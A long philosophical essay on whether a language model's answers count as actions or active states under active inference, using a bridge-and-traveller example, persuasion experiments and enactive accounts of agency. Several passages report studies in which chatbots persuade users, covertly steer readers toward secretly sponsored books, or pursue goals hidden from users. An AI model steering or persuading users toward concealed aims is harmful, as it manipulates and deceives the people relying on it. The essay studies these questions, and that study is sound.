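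Words addressed to a person can also be acts, even though that person has a mind. When a captain tells the helmsman to turn the ship, the captain has acted, and people will say that the captain turned the ship. Managers and judges do most of their work by saying such things. If speech didn't count as action whenever a thinking person had to carry it out, none of these people could accomplish anything by speaking.

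The comparison with a captain's order has a limit, because a captain intends the ship to turn and has the authority to demand it. Suppose a man talking in his sleep mumbles "the bridge is open", and a traveller in the same room hears him and sets off. Under the partition, the states of the sleeper's speech muscles are as active as the captain's, yet hardly anyone would say that the sleeper sent the traveller across. So an answer can still be an active state when a person stands between it and its effect, but neither example shows that a model's answer is an act in the fuller sense, which involves intending to bring something about.

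### When the reader refuses

The traveller can also read "the bridge is open" and stay where they are. Muscles normally contract when they receive a motor signal, so a reader seems a less reliable means of acting on the world than an arm.

The reader's state is among the external states, so the equations already allow the response to depend on the reader as well as on the text. The reader may refuse to act on the answer, which can greatly weaken the dependence of the external states on it. Suppose that half the time the traveller distrusts the model and tosses a coin instead. The probability of crossing is then 0.7 after "open" and 0.3 after "closed", instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and the transfer entropy falls from 0.39 bits to about 0.08. The answer is still an active state, but it has only about a fifth of its former influence.

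Reading an answer usually changes even a reader who rejects it, since they remember it and may trust the model less next time. A critical reader also responds to the text at least as much as a gullible one. Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and according to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. These readers responded to the reasons as well as the recommendation, so their behaviour depended on more features of the text than if they had simply obeyed.

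A reader's refusal would affect the answer's formal status as an active state only if no reader in any possible state ever responded to the text, even by remembering it. The answer would then be like output sent to a disconnected port. Otherwise, the freedom to refuse has more to do with the reader, who is an agent with their own Markov blanket, than with the answer.

### Experiments on opinion

The argument's empirical premise is that answers change what readers believe and do. The definition only requires that some reader would respond to the text, which everyday experience supports. Randomized experiments show the size of the response and the direction of influence. Because chance decides who reads a persuasive text, a later difference between the groups can't be due to what the readers already intended.

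The largest set of experiments measured political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, agreement afterwards was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

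Some participants only read a 200-word message, which is closer to a single answer and excludes any effect of what participants say in a conversation. The reported comparisons imply that such a message moved opinion by about seven points. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52 percent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained. These experiments recorded only participants' stated opinions.

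Most of the effect disappeared in a study with a longer follow-up. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, three of them on attitudes to UK policies, with 6,923 people. AI models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including champion debaters. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

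An active state doesn't need lasting effects, so this decay doesn't count against classifying answers as active states. The decay does weaken the fourth pathway, in which answers gradually change how people think, at least for a single conversation. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Experiments on behaviour

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, that a model's effect on people's behaviour can't be inferred from its effect on their opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with people who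 had chatted about a neutral topic, those the models tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

Across models and persuasion strategies, however, success in changing attitudes did not correlate with success in getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The opinion experiments therefore can't be used as evidence about action. The petition results also provide little evidence about decisions that involve sacrifice, since signing takes only a minute or two.

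The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* had similar results with charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect.

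Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent picked one. The share was 26.8 percent, not significantly different, with a chatbot that only listed the sponsored titles first and described them neutrally. It was 61.2 percent when the chatbot was told to steer people towards those titles. Most of the difference came from the wording of the answers, not from the chat format or the order of the list.

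This experiment also tested how well readers resist persuasion once they are told about it. A warning and a visible "Sponsored" label reduced the share only to 55.5 percent, a change that could be due to chance. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which titles they were promoting, participants could again keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

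In US trials by Lin and colleagues, a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so foreknowledge did not prevent the shift.

Readers are also bad at recognising which claims to reject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the reader's sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. If the same holds for ordinary answers, the traveller's freedom to reject an answer does little to protect them from a confident but mistaken report about the bridge.

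### Advice that people asked for

In most of these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade and the participants were paid to take part. A question-answering model more often talks to someone who came for help. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a situation closer to this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. The figure was above 60 percent even for advice that an automated grader rated high-stakes.

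These numbers are larger than the effect of the answers. In the control group, 59.5 percent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the difference between the groups was 16 percentage points. Some people would have done what the model suggested anyway, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they did. The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

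Answers can also affect people when nobody is trying to persuade them or recommend anything. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal. The trial ran once with students and once with a national online sample. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The measures were questionnaires, so whether anyone changed career is unknown. The two groups also differed in more than the text they read, since only one had a conversation partner.

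## The case that answers are not actions

Someone who denies that a model's answers are actions can still accept the experiments on persuasion. They can agree that the traveller crossed because of the answer and still say that the model did nothing, just as a map does nothing when a walker follows it. Some researchers who developed active inference defend a version of this view, calling generative AI passive because of how it learns. Enactive philosophers, who explain minds by how living things sustain themselves, defend another version, arguing that a language model isn't the kind of thing that can act.

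### Learning without acting

Brains and language models both use generative models, but an organism's model has to predict how the organism's actions will change what it senses. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, treat this difference as fundamental. An organism can test its predictions by intervening in the world, and they consider such tests essential to developing genuine understanding. They call the models that generative AI learns passive because it learns them without such tests.

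The philosopher Andy Clark, who co-wrote the paper, explained the argument for general readers in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). He often sees his cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. An animal that has to choose what to do needs to know which patterns are causal, and it can find out by acting. A language model has only a "verbal fossil trail" of people's actions, such as a sentence saying that Andy trod on his cat's tail. Clark compares it to someone who has a huge library of data from all previous experiments but can't run new ones.

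The comparison also suggests that text can teach causes. Someone who reads the report of a drug trial can learn that the drug lowers blood pressure without giving it to anybody, but they can't check a result that looks wrong or run a new trial. Similarly, a model may have learned from many accounts that closed bridges make travellers turn back, but it can't go and look at a particular bridge.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, call training passive when someone other than the learner selects the data, which doesn't mean that the system does nothing. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that current models can't choose what to read or ignore and have no intentions. None of this limits what a trained model's output can influence. A person who had learned about bridges only from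 books would still be acting if they told the traveller to cross. In the equations that define the partition, the flow of the active states has no term for the system's training.

The argument is stronger against the claim that the model understands what it writes. *Grounded world models* gives the example of the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". People handle things that break before they learn the word "fragile", so they connect the word to expectations they already have. A language model, or a robot built on one, learns the words first. Whether such a system can understand "fragile" is a serious question, but its output can be an active state even if it can't, just as a thermometer's pointer is an active state although the thermometer understands nothing.

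An organism can also act while knowing very little about the world. The nematode C. elegans has fewer than 400 neurons, and Pezzulo and colleagues report that their activity mostly represents the movements the worm can make rather than its surroundings. A language model might instead have a great deal of information about the world and almost no experience of affecting it.

### A baby's cry and a digital coach

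In *Active inference goes to school*, Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024) connect passive learning to agency as well as understanding. Unlike a language model in training, an active inference agent learns by engaging with its surroundings and comes to model itself as a cause of changes in what it senses. In their account, an agent develops its sense of agency this way.

One of their examples is a hungry baby, which expects its cry to bring food and learns that crying makes its parents try various things to settle it. A cry, like the model's answer, works only through other people. But unlike the baby, a model that has learned only from existing text has never had the chance to find out what its own answers bring about.

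Di Paolo and colleagues also cite an experiment with three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp objects well or understand other people's goal-directed actions. After the babies had handled toys with Velcro mittens, they recognised the same actions when performed by an experimenter wearing something similar. This is evidence that acting helps infants understand action, but it doesn't show that a system with far more text than any infant couldn't learn to understand action in another way. Di Paolo and colleagues take no position on whether language models are cognitive systems.

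*Shared worlds, shared minds* suggests a case even closer to a question-answering model, a digital sports coach that could learn from experience, by predicting measures of athletes' performance, which advice helps them most. The coach would have no body and would affect the game only through the athletes, yet Pezzulo and colleagues count this as interactive learning. Suppose the coach and an ordinary language model give an athlete the same advice in the same words. The advice occupies the same place in the partition in both cases. The two systems differ in how they learned to give it, which may affect whether they are agents but not whether their advice is an active state.

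### How much of the difference is one of degree

Kulveit and colleagues think that language models differ from organisms in degree, and that the difference may mostly disappear as feedback between outputs and inputs tightens. This is plausible for training data, because developers can train a model entirely on existing text or partly on answers that the model wrote and people rated. Kulveit and colleagues count the use of ratings as a minimal form of learning from one's own actions.

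*Grounded world models* gives some support to both sides. It says that an interactive stage can follow the passive one but is usually much shorter. It also concedes that nobody yet knows whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some domains, such as space.

Clark thinks closing the loop between action and observation would still leave something out. Many of a brain's predictions are about its own body, such as thirst or hunger, and they matter because they help keep the organism alive. *Generating meaning* calls the result a "sense of mattering", in the summary by Kulveit and colleagues. More feedback wouldn't obviously give a model this sense, since it could receive a record of every crossing and still have nothing at stake in whether the traveller got across. The reply that the difference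 is one of degree is therefore more convincing about learning than about mattering.

### Friston on who issues the prompts

Friston set a stricter standard in a 2025 interview for VERSES's *Karl's Corner*. He works with VERSES, a company that applies active inference to AI, so his interviewer had a commercial interest in the approach he was comparing with language models. He said that an agent can select among different paths into the future. To evaluate what to do next, it needs a generative model that includes the consequences of its own actions. Language models can predict what comes next, he said, but they don't control it. An agent would have to choose whom to listen to and, strictly speaking, issue the prompts itself.

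Friston's requirement makes more sense as one about control over incoming information than as one about who starts the exchange. Requiring an agent to start every exchange would be too strict, since a clerk at a tourist office answers whatever questions visitors bring and is plainly an agent. The clerk still has some control over incoming information, because a clerk who isn't sure which bridge a visitor means can ask, and the reply usually settles the matter.

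A language model can also write "Which bridge?" and so influence its next input. Under Friston's account, it would then matter why the model wrote the question. It might have done so because it predicted that the reply would reduce its uncertainty, or only because such questions often follow vague requests in its training text. The words would be the same either way, so the conversation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In the interview, Friston cited no experiment showing that language models lack a model of consequences.

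His remarks are about what makes a system an agent. In them, he doesn't assign the answer to any other part of the partition, and under the definition of active states he co-authored, it doesn't matter who began the conversation.

### Three conditions and a bacterium

The enactive argument starts from life rather than learning. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros begin with an idea common to many definitions of agency, that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They hold that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions, which they call individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

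Individuality means that a system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism makes its molecules and the membrane that encloses them. A language model depends on people to build it and keep it running. Its answers don't help to maintain it, since the weights are the same whether it writes "open" or "closed". Barandiaran and Almendros add that it's hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the network, the fixed network or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is computing.

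Normativity means that the system's own organisation makes some things good or bad for it. The bacterium has to keep producing itself, so sugar is good for it and a poison that damages its membrane is bad, whether or not anyone judges them so. A language model has a standard of error too, but its developers chose that standard when they trained it, and a wrong answer about the bridge harms the traveller rather than the model.

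Barandiaran and Almendros see a sign of this in models' failure to notice their mistakes until someone asks about them. That failure is less common now, since models that write out their reasoning before they answer often correct a step without being asked. The condition itself still applies, because the standard that makes a step a mistake comes from training.

In the enactive account, however, norms can come from self-sustaining habits as well as from metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a philosopher struggling to write a good paper, whose standards come from an identity that the philosopher's own activity maintains. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, mention smoking, a habit that persists by repetition even though it harms the smoker's body. An artificial system that isn't alive might therefore still be an agent, if it could acquire habits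 that its own activity kept going.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interaction with the environment and regulates that interaction by its own norms. The bacterium does this when it swims up the sugar gradient and absorbs the sugar. This is a separate condition because something can be good for a system by the system's own norms without the system doing it. For example, a nurse's care is good for a hospital patient by the patient's own norms, but the nurse provides it.

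Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model mostly fails here because it reacts to prompts. They also say that it has no internal state, although its activations qualify as internal states under the formal definition. But they concede that, in the right context, feeding the output back in increases the asymmetry towards the model, which can partly escape its reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape" through which it moves.

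The effect can be large even in a plain conversation. If the traveller's question is 20 tokens long and the answer 500, by the last token the model's input contains 20 tokens from the traveller and 499 of its own. Its text also depends on a long series of random draws that the traveller didn't make. But Barandiaran and Almendros are mainly discussing models with added memory, planning and tools, which a question-answering model lacks. They deny that even these extended systems are genuine agents, because the systems would fail the conditions of individuality and normativity.

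### Operations and actions

Barandiaran and Almendros use these conditions to distinguish operations from actions. An operation is defined from outside, as a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state. An action is defined by the agent that carries it out. They use "task" for anything that can be an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does.

Telling a traveller about the bridge is a task in this sense. A bridge keeper who says "the bridge is open" has a reason for saying it and would count a wrong report as a failure. When the model writes the same sentence, Barandiaran and Almendros would say that it performs an operation. They describe its output as structured by purpose but not purposeful. The answer looks helpful because the model learned from the writing of people who were trying to help, and further training keeps it within limits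 that people find sensible. They call such a model an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation without any purpose of its own.

This contradicts Kulveit and colleagues, who say that a model's interactions with users are essentially actions. But the two sides define "action" differently. Kulveit and colleagues count an output as an action if it fills the role of an active state, while Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent with norms of its own. Even if the keeper's sentence and the model's have the same effect on the traveller and the same place in the partition, one can be an action in the enactive sense while the other isn't.

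The enactive argument might bear on the claim about active states, because if nobody can say what the system is, nobody can say which states lie on its boundary. Kiverstein and colleagues report a related criticism by the philosopher Kathryn Nave, who argues that researchers can apply a Markov blanket only once they know how the system is organised. A person has to decide where a language model ends, since it does not make its own boundary the way a bacterium makes its membrane.

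The uncertainty about where to draw the boundary matters less for the answer than for the rest of the model. Whether the boundary surrounds the network's computation, the server or the whole data centre, the text crosses it on its way out to the traveller, who can't directly change what the model emits. A boundary wide enough to include the traveller would change the result, but the doubts about text, network and hardware don't require one that wide. The answer's status does depend on the choice of boundary, as does the status of a thermometer's pointer.

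### Whether a machine could have its own norms

Kiverstein and colleagues accept most of the enactive account of agency but think that active inference can describe it mathematically. They ask how an engineer could build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. Their answer builds on adaptive active inference, in which an agent selects actions by their expected results.

The quantity that guides the selection is expected free energy, a score for possible courses of action. For a sequence of actions π, it has two parts:

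G(π) = −(instrumental value of π) − (epistemic value of π)

Instrumental value is high when the agent expects the actions to produce observations it prefers. Epistemic value is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state of its surroundings. The agent chooses the sequence with the lowest G, and so balances getting the observations it prefers against gaining information.

Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and colleagues in 2020, that can run straight ahead or tumble. In an example with invented numbers, running at first has an instrumental value of 1.0 and an epistemic value of 0.2, so its G is −1.2. Tumbling has values of 0.4 and 1.2, so its G is lower, at −1.6, and the bacterium tumbles. As it learns what tumbling does, the epistemic value of tumbling falls. When that value reaches 0.3, G for tumbling is −0.7, and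 the bacterium runs.

In this simulation, changes in free energy serve as feedback on how well the bacterium is doing. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore suggest that the drive to minimize expected free energy could be an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent. If they are right, an agent could have an intrinsic norm without having a metabolism.

The weak point is the source of the preferences. Programmers gave the simulated bacterium its preference for sugar, much as evolution could be said to have given a real bacterium the same preference. But a real bacterium falls apart without food, while the simulated one loses nothing. Kiverstein and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves, noting that a model of autonomy may lack autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Tom Froese, one of the three, and Shigeru Taguchi had argued in 2019 that an organism exists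 as a result of what it does and that a simulated agent does not.

They also discuss a mathematical objection from Aguilera and colleagues, who studied simple linear systems to find out when the free energy principle applies. Aguilera's group concluded that its equations hold only if the system and its environment interact symmetrically. If so, a system that fits the equations exactly could have active states in the strict formal sense, but the same assumptions would rule out interactional asymmetry, which is an enactive condition for agency.

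Kiverstein and colleagues respond that the equations are idealisations, so a real system can break their assumptions for a time and still conform to them on average. This preserves the theory as an approximation. But if an organism regulates its environment precisely when the assumptions fail, the equations describe its long-run behaviour and omit the moments that make it an agent.

A further difficulty is that an agent with many possible actions can't score them all, so something has to determine which ones are relevant enough to consider. Kiverstein and colleagues admit that most active inference simulations avoid this problem by fixing the options in advance. They expect habits to solve it, because an agent with a history of activity would already find some options more relevant than others. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that neither active inference nor any other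 framework in cognitive science has solved the problem so far.

Even if every objection failed, the proposal wouldn't make an ordinary question-answering model an agent. Computing token probabilities doesn't require the model to compare possible answers by their expected free energy. On Kiverstein and colleagues' account, a text-only system that did compare them this way would be a candidate for an agent with its own norms, even if it only ever wrote "the bridge is open" to the traveller.

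## The answer as input to the reader, and the pair as one system

One can also deny that the model acts by describing the same events from the traveller's side. The traveller saw some words, came to believe that the bridge was open and walked. In this description, the answer was sensory input, like the sight of the river, and only the traveller's muscles acted.

This description is accurate, and it uses a partition of its own, with the boundary around the traveller. The light reaching their eyes is a sensory state, their beliefs are internal states, and the muscles that type the question and carry them across are active states. The river, the phone and the model are all external. When the boundary goes around the model instead, the emitted answer is an active state and the traveller, eyes included, is external. Active states may influence external states, so the answer can be the model's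 active state and also the cause of the traveller's sensory states:

model's computation → answer → traveller's eyes → traveller's beliefs → traveller's muscles

The two descriptions agree even more closely if one ignores the screen and treats the answer itself as what the traveller senses. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, simplify conversation this way. The spoken words are blanket states that both speakers share, and each speaker's internal states are the other's external states. Let w be the answer, q the question and μ_M the model's internal states. For the model, w is an active state, so its flow may depend on the sensory state q, on w itself and on μ_M. For the traveller, w is a sensory state, so its flow may depend on external states (now μ_M), on w itself and on the traveller's active state, q. Both partitions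 therefore give the same equation:

dw/dt = f(q, w, μ_M) + ω

The traveller's internal states do not appear in the brackets, as both partitions require. In this simplified exchange, if the answer is a sensory state of the traveller, it is also an active state of whatever produced it, provided that the producer has a boundary and internal states.

Calling the answer *merely* input requires denying that proviso. The words "bridge open" on an old painted sign are input too, but they aren't an active state of the sign, because nothing behind the paint changes them. A language model's activations do change its text. "Merely" could also mean that no agent produced the words. That may be true, but the partition around the traveller can't establish it, because a person's shout from the far bank that the bridge is open would also be sensory input.

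### Models of two speakers

Active inference researchers have built several models of conversation, and in all of them one party's action is the other's input. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* defines communication as requiring at least two creatures, each able to influence what the other senses.

Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, simulated a pair of songbirds. In each bird's generative model, a slow process controlled a faster one, which set the pitch and loudness of the song. Both processes were chaotic, so small initial differences between the birds grew. The birds took turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listened. When they were too far apart to hear each other, their expectations diverged. Within earshot, they synchronised almost immediately, and the listener could pick up the song where the singer had stopped. Successive stretches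 of song differed, so the birds weren't just copying each other.

Differences in precision explain how one bird's song influenced the other. A listening bird treats sounds as precise, so prediction errors quickly revise its expectations. A singing bird has to treat sounds as less precise because it hears its own song after a slight delay. When Friston and Frith left the precision high during singing, the delayed sound kept producing errors and the song lost its structure. The singer's active states therefore drove the sound, which drove the listener's internal states.

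The birds matched so well because they had identical generative models. Friston and Frith also discuss conversations that mostly change one party, such as teaching. In their own example, the two of them talk about free energy, and Frith's concept of it changes a lot while Friston's changes a little. The bridge conversation is even more one-sided, because the traveller may remember the answer for years but the model's weights don't change.

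The simulation by Friston and colleagues is closer to the bridge example because its two agents ask and answer questions, and the researchers note that it also applies to text messages. The agents play a version of Twenty Questions about a scene with one coloured shape above another. One agent is certain that there is a green square above a red square. The other begins with no idea and chooses the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. After four answers, it shares the confident agent's beliefs and answers two test questions correctly. When the confident agent asked the questions instead, the uncertain one learned much more slowly because the questions weren't aimed at what it didn't know.

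Neither agent could look at the scene. The asker took on the answerer's beliefs, and would have done so even if they had been false. In another run, both agents were uncertain and could no longer reply "I'm not sure". They talked each other into confidently describing a scene that did not exist. The paper calls this a *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people. A traveller who relies only on the model could likewise become certain that a closed bridge is open, and asking the model more questions might not correct the mistake.

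Friston and colleagues first ran the game with a program that looked up the true scene and supplied the answers, and then replaced it with a second agent. They report that the inference and the sensory evidence were identical in the two set-ups, which differed only in what supplied the answers. The asker's side of the exchange is the same in both cases, so calling an answer "input" does not specify whether an agent or a lookup program produced it.

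In *Cycles of Discourse, Speech Dysfluency, and Active Inference*, Parr, Demirel and colleagues (2026) simulate only one party and treat any other speaker as part of its environment. Their agent has a vocabulary of 16 made-up words. It uses the same hidden states for speaking and listening, namely which word is under way, how far along it is and who is talking. The agent has to infer who is talking, and only its own speech comes with matching sensations of airflow and throat movement. In the gaps between words, the agent gave some probability to a silent companion being about to speak. When the companion spoke, the agent's inferences were confused at first, but by the fifth time step it had inferred that it was listening.

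The traveller can use similar evidence, since they didn't feel their own fingers type the answer. From this they can infer that the words came from outside, but not whether an agent wrote them. The simulated agent can't represent that second question, because its model of the other speaker covers only whether someone is there and whether they are talking.

The agents in these simulations perform active inference because researchers built them to. The results show that the theory can treat the same utterance as the speaker's output and the listener's input without contradiction. They are not evidence that a language model forms expectations or chooses its words the way the simulated agents do.

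### A boundary around the pair

One can also draw the boundary around the model and the traveller together. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, explains how to do this for any group of active inference agents, though robots are his main interest. He splits each agent's sensory, active and external states into an inward-facing part, which connects it to the rest of the group, and an outward-facing part, which connects it to everything else. With the letters used earlier, the partition of the group is:

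a_group = every outward-facing a

s_group = every outward-facing s

η_group = every outward-facing η

μ_group = every μ, plus every inward-facing a, s and η

His example is a team of robot footballers. When one player signals to a teammate that a pass is coming, the signal is an active state of that player but an internal state of the team. Running and kicking affect the ball and the opponents, so they are active states of the team.

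In the bridge example, the question and the answer both face inwards, so they are internal states of the pair. The traveller's steps face outwards and are the pair's active states. The model contributes no active states to the pair, because a question-answering model can affect the world only through its text. It does contribute a sensory state, since the developer's instructions enter the context window without passing through the traveller. If the words themselves count as what each side senses, the classification is as follows:

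| Boundary around | The question | The answer | The traveller's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | sensory | active | external |
| the traveller | active | sensory | active |
| the pair | internal | internal | active |

The rows are compatible because each describes a different system. Whether one of these boundaries is the correct one is a further dispute.

The answer stays internal to the pair only while nobody else reads it. If a companion reads the answer over the traveller's shoulder, it directly influences someone outside the pair, which internal states cannot do. The answer would then be one of the pair's active states, unless the boundary were widened to include the companion. The same problem arises if the model's provider stores a copy on its own servers.

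### When coupled agents form a larger agent

The pair needs more than a shared boundary to be an agent, even in the theory's sense of the word. De Vries gives three conditions (E1 to E3) under which a group of active inference agents can be described as one larger active inference agent.

E1 requires the agents to influence each other only through their blankets. One agent's internal states affect its inward-facing actions, which change something the agents share, and that change affects the other agent's senses and then its internal states. The model and the traveller meet this condition because the model has access to the traveller's thoughts only through what they type, and the traveller learns about the network's computation only from the text on the screen.

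Under E2, each agent's inference has to run faster than the exchange between agents. The rapid fluctuations inside each agent then average out, and slower variables are enough to describe the group. In a long conversation, these variables might include the topic and the traveller's trust in the model. The model usually finishes computing an answer before the traveller has read it and replied, so the speeds are roughly right. But the network's activity stops until the next message arrives, rather than settling to an average while the traveller reads. In a conversation with one question and one answer, there is also hardly anything to average over.

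E3 is the hardest condition for the pair to meet. It requires a steady state, in which the probability distribution over all the states of the group and its surroundings stays the same over time. De Vries takes this to ensure that the group behaves as a coherent, self-organising system. The traveller's body comes close to a steady state on its own because it keeps its temperature and chemistry within narrow limits, but the pair does not, because it lasts only a minute, until the traveller puts the phone away.

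*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review of the textbook of that name, explains that a simulated bird that predicts the song but doesn't hear it has a prediction error, which it removes by singing. Either bird can therefore restart the duet, but the question-answering model does nothing to bring the traveller back when they stop typing.

A lasting partnership would be a better candidate. Suppose someone with diabetes asks the same model about every meal for years and follows its advice. The questions, the meals and the person's blood sugar might then stay within a narrow range throughout. But the person would do nearly all the work of keeping the arrangement going, and could replace the model with a dietitian at any time.

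The separation between the pair and its surroundings depends only on E1, so the traveller and the model have a joint Markov blanket, but they don't meet the further conditions for being one larger agent. The conditions also can't show that the model is an agent, because de Vries applies them to components he already assumes are active inference agents. He contrasts such agents with "offline" AI systems, which have no embodied interaction with their environment, and a text-only model is closer to the offline systems.

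### Extended and midtended agency

Some philosophers would count the model as part of the traveller's thinking without using these conditions. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind hypothesis, according to which processes outside the skull can be part of cognition. *Transforming Agency* describes the related example of a potter. The clay's resistance guides the potter's hands, and the jar takes shape through this interaction rather than being copied from a finished design in the mind. People also use notebooks and phones for some of their remembering and drafting. In active inference, Kirchhoff and colleagues have argued that the blankets of living things can nest inside larger ones that include parts of the local environment.

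The extended view has a good argument for calling the answer internal. If the traveller had remembered that the bridge was open, the memory would have been an internal state and would have led to the crossing in much the same way. The answer played the same role as that memory would have, so on this view it shouldn't matter that the answer came from a network on a server rather than from the traveller's neurons.

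How well the comparison works depends on how the traveller uses the model. People usually rely on their own memory without asking whether to trust it. A traveller who has asked the model for directions every day for a year, and no longer thinks about whether to trust it, is using it more like a notebook. A first-time user who wonders whether to believe the answer is treating it more like a stranger's report.

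Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models can become more closely involved in a person's thinking than any notebook. They call the result "midtended" agency because it lies between intentions that form inside a person and thinking that the person has handed over to a passive tool. Their main example is software that suggests how to continue a text as someone writes it. The suggestions draw on the writer's earlier words and style, and those the writer accepts affect the next suggestions. The writer may come to regard a sentence as their own although they never composed it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that if the brain works by prediction, the software may be supplying the predictions that the brain was about to make.

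Suppose the traveller is writing to a friend, types "Let's meet on the other side, the bridge", and accepts the suggestion "is open". It's hard to say where the traveller's thought ended and the software's contribution began, so it's natural to describe the two as one system. In the original example, by contrast, the traveller asked a question, read the reply as somebody else's words and then decided what to do. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably call that assisted agency, in which the model is a helper. The case for treating the answer as internal is therefore weaker for a question-answering model than for writing software, even if the same network runs both.

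Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied how people experience control in longer exchanges. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day, which had conversational goals and strategies that participants didn't know about at first. Across about 75 hours of conversation, control seemed to develop turn by turn, as participants set limits and changed the subject while Day steered. Some felt pushed when Day kept pursuing a topic, and saw it as taking over when it said it was bored and wanted to talk about something else. Participants kept the final say over when a chat began and ended.

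Yun and colleagues call this hybrid agency, but their evidence is mostly about how the conversations felt. People could feel that control was shared whether there were two agents, one agent and a persuasive program, or one larger system. Close coordination doesn't turn two parties into one either. Friston and Frith explicitly reject the idea that the boundaries between their synchronised agents disappear, because each agent still has to manage when to listen and when to speak.

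### Responsibility for the crossing

Suppose the bridge was closed, the model wrote "open" and the traveller was hurt. If the boundary is drawn around the pair, the wrong answer is an internal error, much like a false memory. But when someone is hurt because they misremembered, there is usually nobody else to blame. In this case, a company trained the model, wrote its instructions and offered it to the public. The company is outside the pair, so anyone who looks for responsibility only inside the boundary will overlook the company.

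The comparison with memory is also misleading about whose purposes an answer serves. Day had goals its designers chose, and the chatbot in the experiment with sponsored books steered readers towards titles the researchers had marked. A person's memory can be biased, but no company writes instructions for it. Treating answers as parts of the reader's own mind makes it easier to miss that somebody else may have shaped them for a purpose.

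Treating the model as a separate agent can shift responsibility in another way. Yun and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often blamed AI systems less than humans for comparable wrongdoing. If people treat a wrong answer as the model's own act and then blame the model less, the developer may escape blame as well. Barandiaran and Almendros object to describing language models as agents without intelligence, partly because they think this misplaces human agency and responsibility. They prefer to describe the models as collective intelligence without agency, since the models draw on what huge numbers of people have written.

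The traveller's share of the responsibility doesn't depend on which boundary one draws. Their steps are active states of both the traveller and the pair. The traveller's blame depends on things like whether they had reason to trust the model and whether they ignored a barrier at the bridge. The developer's share likewise depends on what it knew about the model's errors and what it told users.

Being part of a larger system doesn't settle whether the model is an agent either. The players in a football team are agents themselves. A person's memory contributes to what the person does, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. If the traveller and the model did form a single larger agent, the model's role could resemble a player's or a memory's.

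## The case that the partition cannot decide who is an agent

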